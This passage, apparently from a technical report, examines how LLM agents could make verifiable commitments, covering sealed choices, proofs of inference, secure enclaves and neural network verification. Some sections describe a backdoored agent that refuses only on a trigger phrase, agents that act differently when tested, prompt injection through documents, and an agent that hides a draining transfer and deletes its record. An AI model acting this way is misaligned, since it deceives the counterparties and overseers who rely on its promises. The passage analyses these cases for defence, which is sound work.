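The experiments are weaker evidence that reading programs leads to cooperation. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and later relied more on how the opponent had played. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many were variants of tit-for-tat, which can sustain cooperation in repeated games without reading any code. Agents A and B play only one round and have no history to rely on.

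Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-V3 independently write programs that would cooperate with similar programs. Over 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But the agents' instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit-for-tat if it was unclear whether the programs were similar, and following those suggestions alone could produce such results. The researchers did not test whether the programs would withhold cooperation from a dissimilar program designed to cheat.

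### Which programs to submit

Even agents that read code perfectly have to settle on a pair of programs. Two programs that never pay are also in equilibrium, because no program can earn more than 1 against a program that never pays. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs possible in the game that give each player at least what it could secure on its own, which is 1 for each firm in the inspection deal.

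Many of these equilibria divide the gains unequally. Suppose firm B submits a program that pays 60% of the time if A submits a particular matching program, and never pays otherwise. The matching program always pays against B's program and never pays against any other. If A submits the matching program, A gets 1.2 on average and B gets 2.4. A would prefer an equal split, but it would get at most 1 by submitting any other program.

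A could just as well write a program that accepts only an equal split. If the firms insist on different terms, neither program pays and each firm ends with 1. B can be certain that A will follow its published rule, but the firms still have to agree on the rule.

Competition between programs may help with this. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs that had full information about one another and found equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with none, and one in which both players cooperated about 61% of the time. All the populations they simulated with these eight programs ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of those with ten programs. This is encouraging for a market in which firms try out many programs and drop the ones that do badly, but two firms that meet only once have no time to do that.

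### What a program gives away

A firm may have good reasons not to show its program. Cooper and colleagues note that an LLM agent's program could simply be the prompt a person wrote for it. Firm A's prompt might mention the highest price it would pay, or how urgently it needs the inspector's report. B doesn't need these details to check whether A will pay, but it could use them to demand a larger share of the gains.

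Sometimes the firms have to share private information before they can cooperate. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends program equilibrium to such cases by letting programs reveal information only under certain conditions. For example, A's program could disclose a fault in A's production line only if B's program would disclose B's faults in return. Firm A could store the facts outside the program, so that B would not see them by reading the code.

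But B would still see A's strategy, including what A would accept and how it would respond to other offers. To keep its strategy secret, A would need to prove that its program pays whenever B's does, without showing B the rest of the program.

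## The view that cryptographic proof and secure hardware can replace trust

Cryptographers can prove a fact about a message or a program without revealing the rest of it, and some processors can stop a machine's owner from reading or changing a program while it runs. Firm A could use these tools to give B evidence while keeping its highest price secret. Each tool proves something narrow, so B needs to know what it would still have to trust.

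### Signatures and sealed choices

A digital signature shows who sent a message. Firm A creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The private key produces a signature for a particular message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If agent A signs "I will pay", B knows that the message came from someone with access to firm A's private key and that nobody has altered it since. Firm A will find it hard to deny the promise later, which helps B in court or when it reports A's conduct.

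But an opportunist can sign a false promise as easily as a true one. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes a way to check which model produced a commercial chatbot's answer. Song similarly rejects signed receipts, because a receipt is only a statement by the company whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

A cryptographic commitment shows that someone fixed a choice earlier, without revealing the choice at the time. The usual construction uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown text from its hash, or to find two texts with the same hash. To seal a message m, A picks a long random number r and sends B

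c = H(r, m),

where H is the hash function. Later A reveals r and m, and B checks that they give the same c.

The seal is hiding, which means B cannot learn m from c. This depends on r, because without it B could hash "pay" and "do not pay" and see which result matched c. The seal is also binding, because A could change its message only by finding a different pair of r and m with the same hash. With a good 256-bit hash function, finding any two inputs that match takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

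Sealing helps when neither side should choose after seeing the other's choice. Suppose one production line is dirtier than the other, and firms A and B want to toss a coin for the cleaner one. A seals a 0 or a 1, B announces a 0 or a 1, and A then opens its seal. If the sum is even, A gets the cleaner line. B chose without knowing A's number, and A could not change its number after hearing B's. Two firms submitting programs could use the same method by each sending a hash of its program before either sees the other's program.

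A seal does not force anyone to act. A can seal "I will pay", open the seal on time and still keep its money, because sealing the promise does not change the payoffs. It can also refuse to open the seal, for example after losing the toss. The promise becomes a commitment in the economic sense only if A loses something, such as a deposit, by breaking it.

### Proofs about a hidden program

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose firm A has sealed its payment program, and firm B's program is public. A could then prove that it knows a program that matches the seal and pays when it reads B's program. B would learn what A's program does in this deal but nothing about A's highest price. A would not have to prove how its program treats other firms.

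The same idea works for an LLM, although the computation is vastly longer. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement to prove as

y = F(W, x, r).

Here x is the prompt, y is the output, W is the model's weights (its parameters), and r is a random seed that the provider did not choose and that determines any random choice of words. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights once, then attaches a proof to each output.

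A checker can verify the proof without repeating the computation. The prover records the intermediate results, and the proof system turns the claim that every step is correct into claims that certain polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable can agree at no more than d points, so a checker who compares them at a point chosen at random from about 2^124, as in Solberg's system, will almost certainly detect any difference. Solberg calculates an error probability of 2^−103, or about one in 10^31.

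Until recently, such proofs took far too long for a model of useful size. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 44 minutes for each token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one inference by the same model with zkLLM, an older system. Proofs are faster for small models. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a proof for a model with 250,000 parameters in 14 seconds on a laptop, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57 tokens per minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters on ordinary processors.

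Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic built with outside cryptographers. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it processes about 110 tokens per second on one graphics processor (GPU), for a model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Checking the proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Solberg's, the other new system, proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, also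 on one GPU.

Proving an output still takes much more computing time than producing it. FlashProve uses about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software running the same model, and Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. The June 2026 survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* called even the more practical systems of this kind early-stage infrastructure, and overheads this large suggest they still are.

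The two systems also differ in what they keep secret. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so the current version suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture. Infobae says the time it takes to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights, a risk Anthropic left for later work.

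### What a proof of inference leaves out

Both systems prove the output of a modified model. Computers normally run LLMs with rounded decimal numbers, and the result can change slightly with the order in which a processor adds them. A proof needs one exact answer, so these systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard set of texts, the most likely next token in Solberg's version matched the original model's 86.3% of the time. If mismatches were independent, the two models' 20-token replies would be identical about 5% of the time.

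A provider could avoid the mismatch by giving its customers the whole-number version. Solberg found that two other models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics when converted this way. Song objects that commercial providers run the ordinary version, so an honest provider may be unable to prove the answer it gave.

Song's alternative leaves the ordinary model in place and checks randomly chosen pieces of its computation, allowing for small rounding differences. If at least half of the work is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is at most 2^−105. The default guarantee doesn't cover a provider that cheats on slightly less than half of the work, and stricter settings need more checks. Song works alone and has produced full proofs only for fairly small models. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic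 Proofs of Inference* also saves time by checking only part of the computation. Verification took about 12 milliseconds, but the protocol reveals some of the model's weights to the person checking.

A proof may also cover less of a reply than a reader would assume. According to Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, a FlashProve proof by default checks a single token, the model's most likely continuation of the text so far. It doesn't check the random word choices most chatbots make, and someone could cut a reply short without the proof showing it. Solberg's own proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops.

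The main benefit for agent B would be knowing that firm A had not swapped the model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an overview from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers also have a reason to want such proofs, which could expose an insider who tampers with a model. In Song's design, a company also commits to its hidden instructions. Firm A could then prove, without showing B the instructions, that a message at the end of the month came from the same model and instructions as the promise at the beginning.

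But such a proof covers a computation that has already happened. If firm A doesn't run the agent when the invoice arrives, there is no output for a proof to cover, and B learns only that no payment has come.

### Running a program out of the owner's reach

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment or TEE, uses the processor's hardware to keep a program's data secret and to prevent the machine's owner from altering the program while it runs. Outsiders can check what is inside by attestation:

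1. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the processor's maker has certified. The signed statement can include a random number from B, which stops A from reusing an old one.
3. B checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

B also has to know what the expected program does, either by reading it or by trusting someone who has. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the enclaves in AMD's server processors, explains that attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code is correct. If the program has a loophole that lets firm A withdraw its money, the attestation will still be genuine.

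Unlike a proof of inference, an enclave can support a promise about the future. The program can create a private key inside the enclave and never release it. If firm A deposits 3 in an account that only this key controls, the program can pay the inspector as soon as B's 3 arrives, and changing agent A's instructions does not affect the payment. Firm A could still switch the machine off, so the firms need a backup, such as a second enclave elsewhere that can take over before the deadline.

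*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests on one generation of Nvidia GPUs in which running programs in an enclave reduced performance by no more than 7%. A slowdown that small makes it practical to run an LLM in an enclave, though Anthropic says in a post that its own work on this is at an early stage.

### Selling an idea that the buyer could steal

An enclave can also let agents share secrets during a negotiation. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, apply this to inventors, whose problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described decades ago. A buyer will not pay for an idea without seeing it, but once it has seen the idea, it can use it without paying. (The title combines "AI" with "NDA", the common abbreviation for a non-disclosure agreement.)

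Suppose an idea is worth ω = 0.8 if the buyer invests in it, and a fraction α₀ = 1/2 of that if the inventor develops it alone. If the inventor reveals everything, the buyer can take the idea and get 0.8, leaving the inventor with nothing. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and gets 0.4, while the buyer gets 0. Together they get 0.4 less than if the buyer had invested. A promise to pay wouldn't help, because the inventor would have as little reason to believe it as B has to believe "I will pay".

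Now the buyer and the inventor each send an agent into an enclave. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the inventor tells its agent the idea. The inventor's agent reveals the idea to the buyer's agent, which assesses it, and the two negotiate a price. If they agree, the program releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything, so the buyer cannot get the idea without paying.

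Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from trade equally. The price is then

θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

In the example, θ is 0.75 and the price is 0.6. The inventor gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the buyer gets 0.2 instead of nothing. The inventor also has no reason to hold anything back, because it earns 75% of the value of what it reveals and only 50% of the value of what it keeps.

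This works only if the enclave is secure enough for the value of the idea. To make theft harder, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among enclaves run by different companies, so that any k companies could reconstruct it together but fewer could not. Suppose that k companies collude, and that someone detects them with probability pₖ. If they escape detection, each gets ω/k, and if they are caught, each loses C. They have no reason to collude if

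(1 − pₖ) × ω/k ≤ pₖ × C.

Solving for ω gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

Φ = k × pₖ × C / (1 − pₖ).

If the idea is worth no more than Φ, the inventor reveals all of it. If it is worth more and can be divided, the inventor reveals only a part worth Φ. For example, if Φ is 0.5, the inventor reveals 0.5 of the 0.8 and sells it for 0.375. The remaining 0.3 is worth 0.15 to the inventor alone, which brings the total to 0.525. That is less than the 0.6 from full disclosure but more than 0.4.

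Stephenson and colleagues estimate Φ at about $1 billion for an arrangement with five companies, any three of which could reconstruct the secret. They assume that a company caught stealing would lose its whole enclave business, worth $7.5 billion, and that the chance of detection is about 4.4%. They call their assumptions somewhat ad hoc, and the result depends heavily on them. For example, they reach 4.4% by assuming that conspiracies attract extra attention. If each of the three companies instead had an independent 0.5% chance of being found out, the total chance of detection would be about 1.5%, and Φ would fall to roughly $340 million. An outside thief with no enclave business to lose might not be deterred at all.

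The agents can also make mistakes. The buyer's budget limits how much its agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer below the correct price. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that these safeguards preserve most of the gains, but their own calculations are less reassuring. If the buyer's agent is as likely to offer too little as too much, half of all deals fail, however small the errors are. In their worked case, errors can be as large as twice the highest correct price. The buyer then expects

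(6 − 11θ)/24,

averaged over all possible ideas. This is positive only if θ is below about 0.55, which requires the idea to be worth less than about 9% as much to the inventor alone as it is with the buyer's investment. With the θ of 0.75 from the example, the buyer would lose about 0.09 on average. An inventor's agent that accepted slightly low offers would save many deals when the errors are small.

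Zero-knowledge proofs alone would solve the inventor's problem less well than an enclave, because the buyer has to know which facts to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, thinks it is buying a forklift, and ends up with an elephant. Inside an enclave, the buyer's agent can see the whole product before deciding.

### Credible forgetting

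If the inventor and buyer do not agree on a price, the buyer's agent has to forget the idea. A human expert who inspected the idea could sign a promise not to use it, but she would still know it, and the inventor might never find out if she broke her word. A computer program can delete information, but its owner could secretly keep a copy. An enclave can prevent this by running a program that releases only the agreed result and deletes the rest.

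Schlegel and Sun study several situations in which an agent gains by committing itself to forget. In one, which they credit to Wei Dai, a pharmacy sells the same customer a product on two consecutive days. The product is worth v to the customer on both days. The pharmacy doesn't know v, but any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

A pharmacy with a memory would raise its price on the second day if the customer bought on the first, because the purchase shows that v is high, and the customer knows this. In equilibrium, the price is 0.3 on the first day. It rises to 0.6 on the second day if the customer bought, and otherwise stays at 0.3. A customer with a v of 0.6 gains 0.3 whether they buy on the first day or wait, so only customers with a higher v buy on the first day.

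Those customers make up 40% of the total and pay 0.9 over the two days. Another 30% buy only on the second day, for 0.3. The pharmacy therefore earns

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45

on average. If it can show that it will have forgotten the customer by the second day, it charges 0.5 both times. Customers have no reason to hide how much they want the product, so half of them buy on both days, and the pharmacy earns an average of 0.5.

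Forgetting acts as a commitment here, because a pharmacy that can't recognise the customer can't use the first purchase against him. But the customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, and this loss of 0.075 is larger than the pharmacy's gain of 0.05.

Both firms in the inspection deal would benefit from agent B's ability to forget if it needed to check something confidential. Firm A could let agent B look at A's bank balance inside an enclave, where a program reports only whether A can afford to pay and deletes everything else. The result still reveals something, so the firms have to choose carefully what the program reports. In the sale of an idea, for example, anyone who knows α₀ and sees the price can work out what the idea was worth.

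### What someone relying on an enclave has to trust

Users of AMD's enclaves must still trust AMD, the firmware in its processors and some standard cryptographic methods, according to *AMD SEV-SNP*. They do not have to trust the company that owns the machine or the rest of the software on it. But the enclaves don't protect against attackers who have specialised equipment and physical possession of the running machine. Researchers have also shown side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect traces such as timing, though Schlegel and Sun note that careful programming can reduce some of these risks.

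Attacks published in 2025 showed that the physical limit matters in practice. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which researchers with physical access to a machine extracted secrets from its enclaves. It says that a proper fix requires changes to the processor hardware, so software updates alone will not fully protect machines already in use. The danger is lower in a data centre where strangers cannot easily reach the machines.

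Guarding the building does not stop an attack that needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports one that extracted a secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors. Anyone who obtains an attestation key can sign a false statement about which program is running, and B could not tell it from a genuine one.

AMD has responded partly by improving its firmware. A processor can now check its memory for one type of physical attack when it starts, and the attestation shows whether it completed the check. AMD also publishes advisories about other types. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that the recent physical attacks confirm the decision to exclude them from the threats the enclaves are meant to resist. That exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents a server and worries about hackers. But it gives firm B little assurance if the enclave is in firm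 A's office, because firm A then has both physical access to the machine and a reason to cheat.

The firms could instead use an enclave in a data centre that neither of them controls, as long as B can check where it is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure others that an enclave is running in a data centre, and Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding this kind of protection to their arrangement.

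An imperfect enclave may still be good enough for a small deal. Suppose 40% of firms run the promised program in a genuine enclave, and 10% of the others can forge the attestation. If B sees a valid attestation, the chance that it is genuine is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.87.

B needs only 50% to take part in the inspection deal, so it would stay in unless more than two thirds of the dishonest firms could forge attestations. But B should expect more forgeries in larger deals, where an attack that costs a fixed amount is more worthwhile.

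### Choosing between a proof and an enclave

| | Proof of inference | Secure enclave |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | That an output came from a particular model and input | Which program the protected hardware has loaded |
| Extra computing | About 41 to 94 times the original computation | Up to 7% in tests on one generation of Nvidia GPUs |
| What B must trust | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | The processor's maker, its firmware, and the absence of successful physical or side-channel attacks |
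| Can it control a later payment? | No | Yes, if the program holds the money |

A proof of inference relies on fewer parties than attestation does. Song notes that attestation depends on the chip maker's keys and works only on certain chips, whereas anyone with the published commitment can check a proof on an ordinary computer. But the software that checks the proof could contain mistakes. Anthropic's team used the language Lean to verify FlashProve's protocol mathematically and to build a slow reference checker. The faster checker agreed with the reference checker on every test, but Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match exactly.

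Cost rules out proofs for the smallest deals. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, more than the typical payment in Ramji and colleagues' data. That cost is negligible for a factory inspection, but firm B needs an arrangement that actually makes the payment. An enclave that holds both firms' money can do that. The program inside could be a few lines of ordinary code, without an LLM, that B's engineers can read. If the enclave runs in an independent data centre, B still has to trust the data centre and the processor's maker, but neither gains if firm A keeps its money.

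## Does proof about a program show what the agent will do, and do other agents use it?

An enclave that holds both firms' money can settle a deal as simple as the inspection, but many promises depend on what an LLM agent decides later. In those cases, firm B may have excellent evidence of which model and code agent A runs and still have to predict what agent A will do. The evidence also has to influence agent B's decision, because a proof that agent B ignores or misreads helps neither firm.

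### One promise, from the chat to the payment

Suppose the inspector agrees to be paid when it delivers its findings. On the 1st of the month, agent A writes to agent B, "I will pay on delivery." Firm A attaches a valid attestation of agent A's model weights and code. Delivery is due on the 30th.

The promise could fail because of the prompt, since the same weights may produce a reliable payer under one set of instructions and a cheat under another. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with public weights on the same requests under many hostile system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), keeping each model's weights fixed. It counted a prompt as risky for a model if the chance of an acceptable reply fell below a set threshold. For every model and task, at least 42% of such hostile prompts were risky, with 95% confidence.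 The tasks concerned private data, insecure code and toxic language, so the figure doesn't carry over to payments.

An attestation can cover the prompt too. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed architecture that its designers have tested in simulation, compares a hash of the system prompt with that of the approved version just before the model runs, so changing a single word stops the agent. But the approved prompt might say "follow the finance team's instructions for the day", and the team can change those instructions without changing the hash.

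Firm A could also replace the agent's payment tool with one that reports success but sends no money. The same architecture would catch this swap because it checks the tools' code against approved versions, but it would not detect that an unchanged tool was drawing on an empty account.

Agent A also keeps reading messages until the 30th. A colleague might write "leave that invoice", or someone might hide an instruction in a document the agent has to read. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that attackers can exploit an agent in such ways without changing the underlying model. Wei and colleagues' office chats suggest that an ordinary colleague can influence the agent's behavior this way by accident.

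An LLM usually picks its words partly at random, so the agent may pay in one run and not in the next, even with identical inputs. This is one reason Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential showing what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

Finally, agent A might pass the payment on to firm A's finance agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* does not recheck agents that a request reaches later, in another office or organisation.

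Even when the attestation is valid, any of these five weak points can break the promise. If each independently leaves the promise intact 90% of the time, the promise holds 59% of the time, and B should still take part in the inspection deal. If the figure is 80%, the promise holds only 33% of the time, and B should decline.

### When the agent changes or hands over to another

Firm A can also replace the whole agent on the 15th. The attestation would still be true, but only of the agent that ran on the 1st. B could ask for a new attestation just before it pays, but A could still replace the agent in the minutes between the two.

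In an analysis from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Leskelä imagines future agents that rewrite their own code so that others can read them easily. An inspector would still find it hard to rule out that such an agent had changed something in its surroundings before the rewrite. Agent A could schedule a transfer that empties the account on the 29th, delete its record of having done so, and then turn itself into a simple program that fully intends to pay. B could read that program correctly and still not learn about the transfer.

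Agent A might instead set up a successor that has the same goals and controls the same account but never promised anything. B therefore needs evidence about whatever system will control the money on the 30th, and that system may not exist yet.

Firm A could close this gap by depositing 3 in a self-executing contract that pays out only on instructions from one particular network, with a proof of inference to show where the instructions came from. A successor would then have no access to the deposit. But B would still need to know what the network will decide when the findings arrive.

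### What researchers can prove about a neural network

A test shows what a network does with one input. Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given region, or to find an input that violates it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, illustrate the main difficulty with a tiny network. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes

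y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂,

and the next computes z = y₁ + y₂.

The method that needs the least computation calculates a range for each number separately. It finds that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so it puts z between −4 and 4. But z equals 2x₁, which always lies between −2 and 2. If B wanted proof that z stays below 3, this method would return "unknown", although the property holds. Better methods track how y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs, or split the region into pieces and check each one. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the network.

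The table shows the sizes of some of the networks that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier for chatbot safety | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class |
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | The advice is right for given ranges of speed and position |
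| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A tiny change to the pixels does not change the label |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | The same, for one pixel or up to all of them |

Competing teams and other researchers proposed these networks as test problems. A verifier may run out of time on many of them, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof of one property for the larger CIFAR-100 network by spreading the work over two GPUs. Transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, are harder to verify. The two in the competition have at most three layers, and the 32-billion-parameter model in Solberg's proofs of inference is over 400,000 times larger than either.

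The properties are also much simpler than "pays on delivery". A small change to an image is easy to define, but agent A might receive any message. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 messages of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every message, and concludes that practical verification needs inputs with a restricted structure. Firm A could therefore help B by letting the agent that controls the payment read only a form with a few fields, such as the invoice number and whether the findings have arrived.

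Wadhwa and colleagues obtained firm results for much larger models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, by considering one prompt at a time. Their program explores the model's possible replies in order of probability and classifies each complete reply as acceptable or unacceptable. Suppose the replies it has found that order the payment have a total probability of 93%, and the refusals have a total of 4%. The program hasn't yet classified the remaining 3%, so the chance of payment lies between 93% and 96%. This accounts for the randomness in the model's choice of words. But B would need the exact prompt that agent A will see on the 30th, and other people have yet to write part of it.

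Researchers could instead try to understand the mechanism inside the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that this approach has led to proofs about the accuracy of a single-layer transformer trained on an artificial task, "albeit with great difficulty". It says that formal verification of large, general systems is well beyond current methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that finding one mechanism is not enough because others may contribute to the same behaviour. An inspector might correctly identify the part of agent A that favours paying but miss another part that overrides it.

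### Whether advanced agents could inspect one another

Today's limits may not apply to more capable systems. Leskelä suggests that such systems might understand the foundations of intelligence better than human researchers do, and could then redesign themselves to be more compact and readable. Their incentive would be that an agent others can read gets better deals. On this account, early advanced agents would be poor at making commitments, and their successors would be much better at it.

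Agents that could not tell whether one another's commitments were sincere might pay for a far larger system to judge them. This arbitrator would have no other role and no goals of its own. If several agents built it together, no single one could easily bias it. But it would be expensive and would have to keep growing as the agents it judged became more capable. If running it cost more than the agents gained from their deals, they would stop paying for it.

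Leskelä also considers networks of trust. Agent A might understand agent B because they share components, and B might trust agent C because of a shared history. A and C could then use B to check their agreements. This would work only where such links happened to exist.

Leskelä doubts that even a much more capable inspector could read a complex mind. For example, researchers have mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still do not understand most of what they do. But the comparison may be too pessimistic, because the map shows which neurons are connected but not how strongly, whereas an LLM's weights are enough to run the model.

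Agent B might therefore be able to verify agent A's behaviour without understanding how A works. It could run A's network through hundreds of invented situations, including some in which A could cheat unnoticed. Detecting a hidden intention might also be easier for an inspector with access to the weights than hiding one is for a developer. Nobody knows whether that is true of advanced systems, and Leskelä treats the relative difficulty of hiding and detecting intentions as one of the fundamental questions.

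Sceptics reply that an agent may behave differently in use than in a test. Tests can miss rare failures. If agent A refuses to pay in 1% of situations, agent B has about a 37% chance of seeing no refusal in 100 random tests. Wadhwa and colleagues found that their method identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling replies, which suggests that ordinary tests can miss many of them.

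Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. A developer could train agent A to refuse only when an invoice contains a certain phrase, and B would be very unlikely to find that phrase by chance. Duclaux and colleagues' result implies that tests give B no protection if an agent can tell test invoices from real ones. B would do better testing the agent on inputs indistinguishable from real ones, but firm A knows far more than B about what its real inputs look like.

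A contest could show which side is right. One team would prepare several hundred purchasing agents, of which 40% would pay on delivery and the rest would secretly refuse under some condition. A second team would inspect them, with access to their weights, prompts and tools and unlimited test runs. People who did not know which agents were which would then message them for a month. Inspection would be good enough for the inspection deal if more than half of the agents that passed it paid, even when the first team knew the inspectors' methods. If barely more than 40% of those agents paid, B would have learned almost nothing about payment from the proof of which program was running. Some agents should also change their own code or hand over to successors during the month, because an inspection on the first day would miss that.

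### Putting a simple program around the model

Firm A can avoid much of this difficulty by letting a small, readable program enforce the promise. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a public program that runs in an enclave and wraps a developer's agent. Everything the agent reads or writes, and every tool call it makes, passes through this program, which applies a published check. The user receives an attestation that the check ran on that particular reply, while the agent's prompt and code stay private.

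*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) applies rules to single actions. In its example, an agent asks to release new software to customers. A separate program allows this only if signed reports confirm, among other things, that the tests have passed, at least two people have approved the change and no serious security flaws remain. Each report applies only to that request and expires, so the agent cannot reuse old evidence. The program doesn't need information about which model made the request or why.

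Both designs are better at preventing actions than at causing them. Such a wrapper could stop agent A from paying the wrong person or spending the inspection money on something else, but it has nothing to check if A never asks to pay. To keep the promise to firm B, the wrapper has to hold the money and make the payment itself once a signed delivery record arrives, so the LLM only negotiates.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents a system for shared supercomputers that certifies whether an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its authorised job. B would learn more about agent A from such a record than from a hash of its code, but the record covers only what A has done so far, so A could have a perfect record on the 29th and still be about to break its promise.

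Leskelä points out that a simple device leaves the intelligent agent free to get around it. Firm A might persuade the inspector to delay the delivery record until the deposit has expired. The device can also react badly to unforeseen events. Leskelä's example is Cold War nuclear systems, in which unusual weather led to near-launches. Similarly, a payment program would pay for a forged report if the signature were valid.

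The approach therefore suits promises whose conditions a program can check, such as "I will pay on delivery." It does not suit "I will pay if the inspection is thorough," because someone has to judge how thorough the inspection was. If the wrapper leaves that judgement to an LLM, B again has to predict what the LLM will do.

### Ten models and an attestation

Even a perfect proof helps only if the agent that receives it responds sensibly. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) was prompted by an experiment with the board game Diplomacy. LLM players negotiated under rules like those in Stephenson and colleagues' arrangement for inventors, where nothing leaves the enclave unless both sides agree. The researchers expected more alliances, but the players exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances than in the ordinary game. The researchers suspected that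 the players did not understand that their secrets were safe.

They then had ten models play an inventor's agent whose potential buyer asks for the full technical details. There were ten inventions and four versions of the situation, with five runs of each combination, or 2,000 runs in total:

1. The prompt says that there is no enclave and that messages may leak.
2. The prompt says that the agent is in an enclave, but gives it no way to check.
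3. The prompt makes the same claim and tells the agent to call a verification tool before replying. The tool reports a valid attestation.
4. The prompt is the same as in the third version, but the tool reports a failed attestation.

Another copy of Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the ten models, scored each reply from 0 (gave away none of the secret) to 1 (gave away all of it).

| Model | No enclave | Bare claim | Valid attestation | Failed attestation |
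|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
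| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

On average, an unsupported claim of security increased disclosure by about half, and a valid attestation added almost nothing more. A failed attestation reduced disclosure in every model. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models can detect danger but cannot reliably verify safety.

Seven models revealed more after a valid attestation than after the bare claim, with the largest increase in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi K2.5 revealed slightly less, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash revealed far less. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average would rise from 0.39 to 0.54. Developers have since released newer models, so current agents may behave differently.

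The comparison with the bare claim also changes two things at once, because only the agents with the tool were told to verify their surroundings. Those instructions may have made some models suspicious. At least half of the replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed nothing even after a valid attestation, and some of these may have discussed the check instead of the invention.

Comparing the valid and failed versions is a fairer test of whether models use the attestation, because the prompts are identical and only the tool's answer differs. All ten models revealed more when the attestation was valid, but they often responded too weakly to obtain the benefits that Stephenson and colleagues describe.

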